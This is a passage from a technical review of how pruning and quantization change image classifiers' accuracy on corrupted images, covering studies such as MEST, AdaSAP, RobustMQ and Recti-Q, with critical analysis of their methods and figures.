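The gains were largest on noise, the type of corruption on which heavily pruned networks lost the most accuracy in the Google audit. At the highest severity, MEST improved accuracy on Gaussian and impulse noise by nearly 25% in relative terms. A dense ResNet-50 probably classifies few of these images correctly. If it got 8% right, a 25% relative improvement would raise accuracy by two percentage points, to 10%.

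### Removing frequencies from the test images

Wu's team attribute the gains to regularization, which is anything in training that keeps a network from fitting peculiarities of its training images. They argue that a network with a limited number of connections drops its less useful features, which tend to be fine detail. The trained weights offer some support for this, since zeros in the sparse networks clustered in particular channels and left some features almost disconnected. Dense networks showed the same pattern, but with small weights instead of zeros.

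To find out which details the trained networks rely on, the team filtered the test images. They removed either the high frequencies, which blurs the picture, or the low frequencies, which leaves little more than outlines, and measured accuracy as they removed more of the spectrum.

The sparse networks were consistently more accurate than the dense ones on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet when high frequencies were removed from the images, but the two performed about equally when low frequencies were removed. On TinyImageNet, the sparse networks' advantage on blurred images appeared early in training and grew. Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse training makes a network rely less on fine detail, and that this protects it from noise.

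The results on blurred images fit the conclusion that sparse networks rely less on fine detail, but the results on outlines fit it less well. Outlines contain only fine detail, so sparse networks should do worse on them than dense networks, and they did not. Perhaps accuracy on outlines was too low for a difference to show. Otherwise, the experiment shows only that sparse networks cope better with blur. Since blur is one of the corruptions in the benchmark, that would partly restate the finding the experiment was supposed to explain.

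The filtering test also cannot identify regularization as the cause. One way to test this would be to train a dense network with stronger conventional regularization and see whether it shows the same change. Training a sparse network with a fixed random mask would show whether regrowth matters or sparsity alone is enough.

A smaller experiment by the same team gives better evidence that sparsity acts as a regularizer. Mixup is a common regularizer that trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. If sparsity works in a similar way, it should help less when mixup is already used.

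| CIFAR-100-C | Dense | SET | Gain from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixup | 51.68% | 52.60% | 0.92 |
| With mixup | 54.75% | 54.93% | 0.18 |

The gain shrank by four fifths. This suggests that sparse training and augmentation provide largely the same benefit, though Wu's team interpreted the figures as a sign that the two complement each other. Mixup alone improved the dense network by 3.1 points, over three times as much as sparsity did. Wu's team reported no measure of spread, so even this evidence is tentative.

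The lower sensitivity to fine detail may not persist after heavy pruning. Ueno and colleagues added single waves to CIFAR-10 images and compared 90% sparse networks with a dense one. Networks pruned with Optimal Brain Damage made an average of 3.8% more errors than the dense network when the waves were high-frequency and 9.5% more when they were low-frequency.

### Adding sparsity without losing weights

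Pruning makes a network sparse and leaves it with fewer weights. Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, tried to separate these two effects by enlarging the network as they made it sparser, keeping the number of nonzero weights, which they call the network's capacity, constant.

The method comes from *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020). It removes weights at random before training, in proportion to the size of each layer, and never changes the mask. Doubling the number of channels in every layer roughly quadruples the weights, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. To return to the original number, the method must delete three quarters of them. In general, widening by a factor of k requires a sparsity of

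s = 1 − 1/k².

Timpl and colleagues started from a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 with 16 channels in the first layer, a quarter of the usual width, and from a plain network with one hidden layer. A network four times as wide needs about 94% sparsity to keep the same number of weights. In other experiments they added layers instead of channels. They tested the networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

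Accuracy on corrupted images first improved as networks became both wider and sparser, then fell at extreme sparsity. On the CIFAR sets, the improvement appeared for all seven corruptions plotted separately, including shot and impulse noise. Adding layers gave a similar pattern but reached its limit sooner, because a deep network with few connections per layer is hard to train. VGG networks had trouble converging with about 10% of their weights left.

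The team also checked whether sparsity hurt particular categories, as it had in the Google audit. Accuracy on each network's worst category did not fall as sparsity rose.

The results appear only as graphs, and each plotted point is the average of three networks, each tested on 1,000 random images. At 50% accuracy, a test on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the steady trends are more reliable than any single comparison.

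Timpl and colleagues concluded that compressed networks lose robustness because they lose capacity, not because they are sparse. The experiment supports the point about sparsity well, because a network with 80% or 90% of its connections missing can match or beat a dense network with the same number of weights. The MIT pruning study left open whether someone with a fixed memory budget should choose a sparse network or a small dense one. Given these results, the wide sparse network looks better for corrupted images, but it produces more activations than the narrow one, and these take up memory while the network runs.

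Pruning changes more than the number of weights, so lost capacity may not fully explain why pruned networks are less robust. Timpl's team also trained wide networks densely and then deleted the smallest weights without retraining. Accuracy on corrupted images fell at lower sparsity than in the networks trained with a mask, although the number of remaining weights was the same. In Ueno's experiments, which weights were removed also mattered at equal sparsity. Lost capacity may well limit robustness, but many pruned networks seem to fall short of that limit for other reasons.

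Clean accuracy improved along with corrupted accuracy. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* had already found that widening a network at a fixed weight count improves clean accuracy up to a point. Timpl's graphs therefore show that wide sparse networks classify corrupted images better, but not that they have higher effective robustness.

### Looking for flat regions before pruning

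Another possible explanation is the flatness of the training loss around the final weights. Where the loss is flat, small changes to the weights barely affect it, so pruning, which changes the weights, should do less harm. Bair and colleagues built a pruning procedure called AdaSAP on this idea and argued that flatness also protects against corrupted images.

AdaSAP removes whole channels from a trained dense network in three stages:

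1. For 10 epochs, it trains the network with harmful nudges to the weights, as in the sharpness-aware training that Ueno's team used, but with larger nudges for less important channels.
2. It removes the channels with the smallest weights over about one epoch, while the nudges continue.
3. It trains the remaining network for 79 more epochs with nudges of the same size for all channels.

The maximum nudge for channel i in the first two stages is

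ρᵢ = ρ_max − (ρ_max − ρ_min) · (sᵢ − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

where sᵢ is the channel's importance score, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in the network. Bair's team set ρ_min to 0.01 and ρ_max to 2. If scores run from 0 to 10, a channel with a score of 1 gets a limit of 1.80 and one with a score of 9 gets 0.21. The training thus works hardest to flatten the loss around channels that it will probably remove.

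The table compares AdaSAP with ordinary magnitude pruning of channels, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Weights kept | Ordinary pruning | AdaSAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (dense) | 77.32%, 42.46% | – |
| 76–77% | 77.32%, 40.73% | 78.29%, 43.22% |
| 40–44% | 76.83%, 39.27% | 77.27%, 41.23% |
| 20% | 73.80%, 35.27% | 74.63%, 37.30% |

Ordinary pruning of a quarter of the weights left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.7 points, a clear case of disproportionate loss. AdaSAP improved corrupted accuracy by 2.0 to 2.5 points over ordinary pruning, much more than the variation between runs. The paper's headline figure of up to 6 points comes from a comparison with another pruning method, whose clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower than AdaSAP's.

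With 20% of the weights remaining, AdaSAP lost 2.7 points of accuracy on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones, compared with 3.5 and 7.2 for ordinary pruning. AdaSAP reduced both losses at this size, but only slightly changed the ratio between them. With either method, the loss on corrupted images was about twice the loss on clean ones.

It is harder to say whether flatness is responsible. Much of the improvement depends on scaling the nudge to the size of each weight. Without this scaling, AdaSAP scored 35.86% on ImageNet-C at 20% of the weights, only 0.6 points above ordinary pruning. Also without scaling, omitting the nudges throughout the last stage, which Bair's team call "robustness encouragement", changed accuracy on corrupted images by just 0.02 points.

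Flatness also did not clearly reduce the accuracy lost to pruning itself. The team measured clean accuracy just before and after removing channels, again without the scaled nudges. When they cut the network to 20% of its size, accuracy fell by 20.2 points with AdaSAP and 20.6 with ordinary magnitude pruning. At 43%, it fell by 7.5 points with AdaSAP and 4.6 with ordinary pruning. AdaSAP's network was still more accurate afterwards, but only because it had been more accurate before pruning.

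Direct measurements of flatness are also ambiguous. Bair's team calculated the steepest curvature of the loss for a version of AdaSAP designed to speed up the network. Just after pruning, the curvature was 16.8 with AdaSAP and 93.8 with ordinary training. By the end of fine-tuning, it was 7.7 with AdaSAP and 8.2 with ordinary training, so the finished networks were almost equally flat by this measure.

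The AdaSAP study did not include a dense network trained with the same nudges, which might have gained as much as the pruned ones. Ueno and colleagues later included this control in their tests on ImageNet-100, where they removed individual weights instead of channels. At 80% sparsity, AdaSAP's accuracy on corrupted images was only 35.7%, about 5 points below Optimal Brain Damage and 9 below the dense network, although all three networks were trained for flatness. AdaSAP also had the lowest accuracy on clean images, at 77.5%. Because AdaSAP was designed to remove channels, this is not a fair test of the whole procedure, but it shows that training for flatness alone does not prevent large losses at high sparsity.

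Adjusting the nudge for sparsity changed corrupted accuracy by only −0.5 to +0.8 points across all four pruning criteria in the same study. *SAFE*'s advantage over ADMM pruning is somewhat better evidence that flatness helps, because SAFE is ADMM with a search for flat regions added.

Researchers also disagree about whether sparsity makes the loss flatter or steeper. Timpl's team added random noise to each trained weight in proportion to its size. Their sparser networks lost accuracy more slowly as the noise increased, which suggests a flatter region. In *ZO-SAM*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the loss surface instead became steeper and narrower at 90% and 95% sparsity, and that the training updates became noisier. They added a form of sharpness-aware training that needs less computation to SET and other sparse methods, and reported better accuracy on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10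 images.

The two findings are compatible if having fewer weights is what makes the loss steeper. Ji's networks lost weights as they became sparser, while Timpl's grew wider and kept the same number. Lost capacity and lost flatness would then be parts of one explanation, in which fewer weights make the loss steeper and a steeper loss makes the network less robust. Testing this would require varying the number of weights and the flatness separately, which none of these studies did.

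## A benchmark of ImageNet classifiers trained at 2 to 8 bits

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, so it may not fail in the same way as pruning. Xiao and colleagues built RobustMQ to test how quantized ImageNet classifiers handle corrupted images. They concluded that quantized networks are less robust to corruption than full-precision ones, and that using fewer bits makes them less robust. Accuracy on corrupted images did fall in this way, but judging by the benchmark's figures, low precision seems to explain only part of the loss.

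The team started from four trained convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, RegNetX-600M (found by an automated search over designs) and MobileNetV2 (a light network for phones). They retrained each one with three methods of quantization-aware training at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, which makes 48 combinations. Twelve of these failed to learn. Nine of the failures were at 2 bits, so the 2-bit results come from only three of the 12 combinations tried. The other three failures were with the DoReFa method on MobileNetV2.

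### Three ways to set the range

A quantizer represents values within a limited range. With a fixed number of bits, widening that range reduces clipping but makes the steps coarser. The three methods in RobustMQ differ mainly in how they set the range. In the example below, a layer produces an activation of 2.6 and the network is quantized to 4 bits, which gives 15 steps above zero.

| Method | Upper limit for activations | Example setting | 2.6 becomes |
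|---|---|---|---|
| DoReFa | Fixed at 1 | Step of 1/15 | 1.0 |
| PACT | A limit α, learned in training | α = 2, step of 2/15 | 2.0 |
| LSQ | 15 times a step s, learned in training | s = 0.2, limit of 3 | 2.6 |

DoReFa's fixed limit works because most activations in common networks fall between 0 and 1. PACT learns its limit, but only activations above the limit influence the update, because changing the limit, α, doesn't affect the others when rounding is ignored. PACT quantizes weights the same way DoReFa does. LSQ learns the step size for both weights and activations. The step size affects how every value rounds, so LSQ can balance rounding errors against clipping errors.

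All three methods train on clean images, so none of them prepares its range for noise or fog.

### Accuracy at each width

LSQ is the only method that worked at every bit width on both ResNets. The table's last column gives the part of the loss on corrupted images that the change in clean accuracy does not predict.

| Network | Bits | Clean | Corrupted | Point drop, corrupted | Relative drop, corrupted | Unexplained points |
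|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32 | 71.06% | 32.78% | – | – | – |
| | 8 | 71.31% | 31.70% | 1.08 | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| | 6 | 71.10% | 31.67% | 1.11 | 3.4% | 1.2 |
| | 4 | 70.52% | 30.95% | 1.83 | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| | 2 | 65.97% | 26.42% | 6.36 | 19.4% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 76.63% | 40.37% | – | – | – |
| | 8 | 77.54% | 40.06% | 0.31 | 0.8% | 1.7 |
| | 6 | 77.36% | 40.04% | 0.33 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
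| | 4 | 76.99% | 39.48% | 0.89 | 2.2% | 1.4 |
| | 2 | 69.83% | 29.64% | 10.73 | 26.6% | 1.8 |

The prediction uses the slope of the line fitted earlier to the ResNets that Taori and colleagues tested, moved so that it passes through each full-precision network:

logit(predicted corrupted) = logit(full-precision corrupted) + 1.117 · [logit(quantized clean) − logit(full-precision clean)].

RobustMQ's own two full-precision ResNets give a slope of 1.13, so the choice of line matters little here.

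At 2 bits, ResNet-50 lost 6.8 points of accuracy on clean images (8.9% of its full-precision accuracy) and 10.7 points on corrupted ones (26.6%). Xiao's team described the damage to 2-bit networks as far exceeding the drop in clean accuracy. But a full-precision network with the same clean accuracy as the 2-bit ResNet-50 would be expected to lose about 8.9 of those 10.7 points. At 8 bits, the loss on corrupted images is small, but clean accuracy doesn't predict any of it, because clean accuracy went up.

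By the same calculation, each of the 36 working networks loses between 0.5 and 2.1 points more than predicted. The average excess is similar at all four bit widths, between 1.1 and 1.3 points. Any single shortfall of this size is within the ordinary scatter around such lines, but 36 in the same direction are harder to attribute to scatter. However, the networks share only four full-precision baselines, and the line comes from ResNets and may fit the other two designs less well.

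A constant shortfall would be surprising if rounding caused it, because rounding errors are tiny at 8 bits compared with those at 2. Retraining is an obvious possible cause, since every quantized network had extra training on clean images and its full-precision parent did not. ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which rounding would not be expected to cause, so the extra training probably changed the network in other ways too. Xiao's team could have settled the question by retraining a full-precision network on the same schedule, but did not.

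When memory is fixed, the number of weights matters more than the choice between 4 and 8 bits. If every weight takes the stated number of bits, a 4-bit ResNet-50 needs about 12.8 megabytes and an 8-bit ResNet-18 about 11.7. With LSQ, the ResNet-50 is 7.8 points more accurate on corrupted images. This advantage disappears at 2 bits. A 2-bit ResNet-50 takes 6.4 megabytes and a 4-bit ResNet-18 takes 5.8, but the ResNet-50 is slightly less accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

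### Which corruptions did the damage

Xiao and colleagues report that impulse noise harmed the ResNets and RegNetX-600M most, while glass blur harmed MobileNetV2 most. Changed brightness harmed all of them least. Quantized ResNet-18 networks lost an average of 76% of their clean accuracy under impulse noise and 16% under changed brightness. A shorter version of the work, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives about 50% and 10%, which seem to be the same losses in percentage points.

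These figures compare accuracy on corrupted images with accuracy on clean ones, so they mostly measure how hard each corruption is. The full-precision ResNet-18 loses 72% of its accuracy under impulse noise and 15% under brightness. Measuring quantization's effect requires comparing the quantized and full-precision networks on the same corruption.

With LSQ at 2 bits, ResNet-18 lost the most points on pixelation (9.0), contrast (8.4) and fog (8.2). It lost an average of 6.4 points on the three types of noise and the same average on the other twelve corruptions. Google's pruned ResNet-50 lost almost three times as much on noise as on most other corruptions. The difference may be partly because this ResNet-18 classified only about 23% of the noisy images correctly before quantization, so it had less accuracy to lose. Relative to accuracy before quantization, its largest drop was still on impulse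 noise, at 36%.

The pattern is different again at 8 bits. All three methods left ResNet-18's accuracy on Gaussian noise within about 0.3 points of the original and slightly raised its accuracy on brightness. The losses were on corruptions that remove detail, such as defocus blur (2.3 to 2.4 points) and pixelation (1.9 to 2.3 points), and with LSQ also on contrast. The network seems to rely somewhat more on fine detail than before, which retraining on clean photographs could plausibly cause.

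### Image sequences

A classifier whose answer keeps changing during a video is a nuisance, even if its average accuracy is acceptable. Xiao's team tested for this with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of sequences of more than 30 frames. In each sequence, a photograph gradually changes, for example by brightening, tilting or blurring. The team measured how often the predicted category changes from one frame to the next.

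Predictions became less stable at lower precision. With LSQ, ResNet-50's prediction changed on 7.9% of frames at 8 bits, 8.6% at 6, 11.1% at 4 and 20.7% at 2, compared with 7.2% at full precision. Between 8 and 4 bits, the rate rose by 40% while clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The increase was greatest for smooth changes. For ResNet-18 at 4 bits, the rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% under gradual brightening, but only from 16.4% to 17.5% under Gaussian noise.

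A simple calculation suggests why rounding might have this effect. Suppose an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, which are a distance s apart, and the next frame changes it by a smaller amount d. The change crosses a boundary with probability d/s, and the rounded value then jumps by s. So

average change = (d/s) · s = d,

average squared change = (d/s) · s² = d · s.

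When the rounding step s is wider than a change d in an activation, rounding preserves the average change but multiplies the mean squared change by s/d, from d² to sd. DoReFa's steps at 2 bits are 1/3 wide, so a change of 0.02 becomes a few large jumps, and its mean square grows about 17-fold. At 8 bits the steps are smaller than the change, so rounding has almost no effect. This explanation fits the measured trend but is conjecture, because RobustMQ records the networks' predictions and not their activations.

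### Decoding and resizing

The benchmark also includes 14 ways of preparing the same photograph: three JPEG decoders and eleven resizing modes. Engineers usually train a network on a server with one image library and run it on a device with another, or with a decoder built into the chip. Decoders differ slightly in how they carry out the inverse cosine transform that turns a JPEG file back into pixels, and resizing modes differ in how they compute new pixels from old ones, but a person would rarely notice the difference in the resulting image.

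The decoders hardly mattered. For the 8-bit LSQ version of ResNet-18, they changed accuracy by 0.05 points. Resizing mattered a great deal.

| ResNet-18 | Full precision | LSQ, 8 bits | LSQ, 4 bits | LSQ, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, Pillow library | 70.21% | 70.73% | 69.82% | 65.01% |
| Cubic, Pillow | 70.66% | 70.73% | 69.77% | 65.04% |
| Cubic, OpenCV library | 70.53% | 67.95% | 67.01% | 62.15% |
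| Nearest neighbour, OpenCV | 69.21% | 66.05% | 64.74% | 59.44% |

Pillow and OpenCV both have a resizing mode called "cubic", but the 8-bit network's accuracy differs by 2.8 points between them. When Pillow shrinks a picture, it averages over all the pixels that each new pixel replaces, while OpenCV's cubic mode samples only a few of them and leaves jagged edges. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and gives an even rougher result. Deploying the 8-bit network with the wrong resizing mode can reduce clean accuracy more than going from 8 bits to 4 does.

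Xiao's team see this sensitivity as a weakness of quantized networks and say that it eases as bits are added. Their results show little sign of easing between 4 and 8 bits. The standard deviation of ResNet-18's accuracy across the 14 variations is 0.53 points at full precision. For LSQ it is 1.82 at 8 bits, 1.90 at 4 and 2.05 at 2, and DoReFa is steadier at 6 bits than at 8. Nearly all of the increase appears between the original network and any retrained one, as does the unexplained loss on corrupted images. If the retraining used a single resizing mode, the networks may simply have adapted to it. Whatever the cause, the device should prepare images the same way as in training.

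### Rounding or clipping

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, derive the effect of rounding for the simplest possible case, a single linear layer whose weights lie between −a and a. At n bits the step is 2a/(2ⁿ − 1). If rounding errors spread evenly over one step, their variance is

a² / [3 · (2ⁿ − 1)²].

Each error multiplies the input it is attached to. The added squared error on a noisy image is therefore proportional to

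(variance of the clean image + variance of the noise) / (2ⁿ − 1)².

Rounding does more harm on noisy images because the errors in the weights multiply the noise as well as the image. It also does harm without noise, because the formula has a separate term for the clean image. If the noise has a quarter of the image's variance, the penalty from rounding is 25% higher than on the clean image.

The formula also predicts that the penalty at 4 bits should be (255/15)² = 289 times the penalty at 8 bits, but in RobustMQ the unexplained loss was about the same at both. A linear layer is a poor approximation of a ResNet, and quantization-aware training lets the weights compensate for rounding, but neither point obviously explains so large a discrepancy.

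Clipping is a more plausible cause than rounding of a loss that does not depend on bit width. DoReFa clips activations at 1 whether it uses 2 bits or 8. If noise or strong contrast pushes activations past that limit, the network loses the differences between them at any precision. RobustMQ does not report how many activations this affects. Retraining a full-precision network with clipping but no rounding would separate the two effects, and retraining one with neither would isolate the effect of retraining.

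### Why attacks gave the opposite result

Xiao's quantized networks usually withstood deliberate attacks better than the originals, and they did better still with fewer bits. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy under the weakest attacks, which change each pixel by at most half a brightness level out of 255.

| ResNet-18 | FGSM | PGD | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 26.36% | 13.96% | 1.30% |
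| DoReFa, 4 bits | 31.50% | 19.39% | 2.86% |
| LSQ, 4 bits | 35.95% | 21.27% | 1.78% |
| DoReFa, 2 bits | 37.66% | 26.61% | 5.55% |
| LSQ, 2 bits | 46.85% | 33.01% | 3.73% |

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the loss. PGD repeats this many times. The last column counts only images that a network classifies correctly under all the benchmark's weak attacks, including AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

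FGSM and PGD both rely on an informative gradient, and quantization makes the gradient less informative. The attacker has to ignore rounding when computing the gradient, as in quantization-aware training, so the gradient is only approximate. Clipped activations pass back no gradient. An attack can therefore fail because the gradient was misleading, even though another change of the same size would cause a misclassification. Researchers call this gradient masking.

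LSQ beats DoReFa under FGSM and PGD but loses to it once the stronger attacks are included, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Xiao and colleagues report no test for masking, such as generating attacks on the full-precision network and trying them on the quantized one. Some of the benefit may still be real, since with every attack included, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 11.1% at 2 bits with LSQ, and to 13.7% at 4 bits with PACT.

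This benefit is limited, because the medium and large attacks in RobustMQ reduced accuracy to almost zero at every bit width. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports the same for ordinary quantized networks at the usual attack strength of 8 levels out of 255, though fewer bits did help against weaker attacks. In networks that used adversarial training, robustness was slightly higher at 6 bits than at full precision, then declined with fewer bits.

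The two trends do not really contradict each other. The attacks that fewer bits help against change an image far less than visible fog or noise does, and they are computed from the model's gradient. Corruptions such as snow don't depend on the gradient, so masking it doesn't protect against them.

### Later benchmarks

Results from Deng's team agree with the downward trend. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, an 8-bit ResNet-50 classified 18.3% of images correctly, while one with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations classified only 3.9% correctly. The team found the same general trend in transformers quantized after training. Without the ResNets' accuracies on clean images, it is unclear how much of their drop is out of proportion to the loss of clean accuracy.

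AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024), in *QGen*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a method similar to LSQ. They treat rounding as random noise Δ added to the weights w during training. To a first approximation, the training loss becomes

original loss + average of (Δ · ∂output/∂w)².

The second term penalises networks whose output is very sensitive to changes in the weights, so quantization should push training towards flat regions of the loss. On ImageNet-C, the 8-bit ResNets and MobileNetV2 had a smaller gap than the full-precision networks in almost every test, and the 4-bit ResNets usually did too. MobileNetV2 usually did worst at 2 bits.

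The gap is the loss on corrupted test images minus the loss on clean training images. It can shrink because the training loss rose, or because the network became less confident in its wrong answers, which lowers the test loss without correcting any of them. For ResNet-18 under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the gap fell from 7.65 to 5.62 at 8 bits. A higher training loss can't explain a drop that large, but lower confidence may explain much of it. Like RobustMQ, the study lacks a control for extra training, since the full-precision networks were public downloads and the quantized ones had 120 more epochs of training. AskariHemmat's team, unlike RobustMQ's, quantized only the weights, so if clipped activations cause the damage in RobustMQ, these networks would have avoided it.

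Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, quantized both weights and activations and still found a benefit. They tested ten CLIP-type models, which classify a picture by matching it to written descriptions. At 8 bits, robustness on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3 improved by a relative 8.9% on average, while robustness to natural changes such as sketches and unusual photographs got slightly worse. The 8.9% average covers only quantized models that lost less than 2% of their clean accuracy.

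Their explanation is that rounding obscures the weakest components of a model's internal features, so the model relies on strong, coarse ones instead. They measured the rounding error directly and found that it was larger relative to weaker components. The link between weak components and fine image detail is an inference. The 8-bit ResNet-18 in RobustMQ does not fit this explanation well, because a network that relied less on fine detail should have been more robust to defocus blur, which caused one of its largest losses.

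## Four-bit vision transformers for robots

Every quantized network in the RobustMQ benchmark went through extra training, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss on corrupted images came from rounding. Post-training quantization, which is popular for small devices, avoids this problem by skipping the extra training. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) tested it mainly on DeiT vision transformers. The University of Maryland team was concerned with robots, whose vision systems may read stop signs in clear weather but misread them in rain after being shrunk to fit the onboard computer. The experiments used standard image collections, not footage from robots.

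### Losses with 4-bit weights

The Maryland team quantized the weights to 4 bits but did not quantize the activations. Their method, half-quadratic quantization, sets its rounding parameters without calibration images, so a badly chosen calibration set cannot explain the accuracy losses. They applied it to ResNet-50 and three sizes of DeiT. The three DeiT transformers lost only 0.5 to 0.9 points of accuracy on clean images. The table gives DeiT-small's results on the four corruptions that the team presents as its worst cases, all at the highest severity. The last column shows the effect of the team's proposed repair.

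| DeiT-small | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% | 78.94% | – |
| Contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 36.52% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 29.30% |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 26.67% |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 29.19% |

The line fitted earlier to ordinary ResNets predicts that a network losing 0.9 points on clean images would lose about 1.4 points on each of these corruptions, but DeiT-small lost 3.9 to 5.6. The line is only a rough guide here because it comes from a different kind of network and from averages over all severities, but the losses are well above its prediction.

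They are also the worst four of the 15 corruptions. If DeiT-small lost 1.5 points on each of the other 11, its average loss at this severity would be about 2.3 points, a much less alarming figure. The team's tables include no ImageNet-C results for DeiT-tiny or DeiT-base.

The 3-bit result is harder to attribute to selection. Clean accuracy fell 6 points to 73.61%, while the mean over the same four corruptions fell from 34.0% to 12.05%, well below the fitted line's prediction of about 26%. A developer who tested only on clean photographs would miss that the classifier had lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on the hardest images. At 2 bits the network was unusable, with a clean accuracy of 4.61%.

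*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, in a much smaller test of 100 images before and after blurring. Both versions scored 97% on the blurred images. On the original images, the 16-bit version also scored 97%, while the 4-bit version scored 100% because the researchers had picked only images it already got right. The paper treats the 4-bit version's drop as a sign that quantization hurts robustness to blur, but choosing images this way can produce an apparent loss by itself, since the 4-bit score could not rise.

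### Retraining the last layer

The Maryland team's repair leaves the quantized network as it is and adds a low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction, to the final layer. If u is the list of features entering that layer and W its table of weights, the category scores become

z = (W + (α/r) · B · A) · u.

A has r rows and one column per feature, and B has one row per category and r columns. With r = 64, DeiT-small's 384 features and ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the adapter has 64 × (384 + 1,000) weights, or about 89,000. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Training then adjusts A and B for five epochs on only clean photographs, 5% of the ImageNet training set, optionally with the full-precision network as a teacher.

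The adapter changes only how the last layer weighs the features u, which stay exactly as the quantized network computed them. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues describe this as correcting features that quantization has distorted, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. The adapter can compensate for a distortion that is similar from image to image, but it cannot restore information that rounding has destroyed.

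The adapter recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost on contrast, but only 0.27 to 0.42 points on each of the three types of noise, less than a tenth of the loss. At 3 bits, it raised mean accuracy over the four corruptions from 12.05% to 14.24%, still 20 points below full precision.

The adapter may not be repairing quantization damage at all. In the study's ResNet-50, quantization lowered accuracy on impulse noise only from 19.83% to 19.68%, but the adapter then raised it to 27.04%. Repairing a loss of 0.15 points cannot explain a gain of more than seven points, so retraining the last layer evidently made this network more robust to noise for some other reason.

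The "4-bit" ResNet-50 was also hardly compressed, shrinking only from 97.79 to 91.02 megabytes. Its last layer has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, and storing those at 4 bits instead of 32 saves about 6.8 megabytes (in units of 2²⁰ bytes), almost exactly the reported difference. The convolutional layers, which hold 92% of the weights, apparently stayed at full precision. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, the last layer is tiny, and the network's size stayed at 90.03 megabytes. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about convolutional networks with 4-bit weights.

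The team report no control with the same adapter on the full-precision DeiT-small. If the adapter raised accuracy on contrast-corrupted images by 2 points there too, only about 0.7 of the 2.68 points would count as repair of quantization damage. In *Fixing Quantization with Lightweight Adapters*, Mohammadi (2026) placed low-rank adapters inside quantized transformers and in some cases got higher accuracy than the original full-precision network, which suggests that adapters can do more than repair quantization damage.

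The source of the gain may not matter much to someone who has already deployed a quantized network. The adapter adds a third of a megabyte to DeiT-small, and a robot could download it without replacing the rest of the model. The smallest version takes 6 kilobytes, but that figure is for PACS, which has seven categories. There it raised DeiT-small's accuracy on sketches from 64.57% to 65.34%, compared with 68.59% at full precision.

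At 4 bits per weight, DeiT-small should shrink to an eighth of its 84 megabytes, or about 10.5. The quantized version took up 26, so part of it must have stayed at higher precision or the storage format must have added a lot of overhead. A full-precision DeiT-tiny needs only about 21 megabytes. It is less accurate on clean photographs (72.16%), but without its accuracy on corrupted ones, we can't tell which model would be better for a robot with 26 megabytes to spare.

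### Quantizing the activations too

In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantized the weights and activations of four small transformers with the same architecture that differ only in their training. Two were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset with about 22,000 categories. The table gives clean accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

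| Network and training data | Full precision | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 8-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 4 bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ImageNet only | 79.8% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 67.9% |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 81.3% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 66.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k first | 81.3% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k first | 82.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 65.3% |

At 6 bits, every network stayed within 1.4 points of its full-precision accuracy. At 4 bits, they lost between 11.9 and 17.4 points, and the network that was least accurate at full precision became the most accurate. Kuang and Wong suspect that DeiT's heavy data augmentation helped it by leading training to a flatter region of the loss. This is a guess, because the networks differ in several training settings at once.

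Bouguerra and colleagues offer another way to anticipate such differences. Across their CLIP-type models, the accuracy lost to quantization correlated strongly (0.91) with the accuracy lost to random deletion of weights. Models with redundant weights seem to tolerate both.

Kuang and Wong also tested whether the networks could tell ImageNet photographs from pictures of other things. At 4 bits, this ability fell by 15.0% and 19.2% for the two networks trained on ImageNet-22k, and by 9.5% and 12.0% for versions trained on ImageNet alone. Recognising unfamiliar content is a different task from classifying a noisy picture of a familiar object, so the networks trained on ImageNet alone may not also lose less accuracy on corrupted images.

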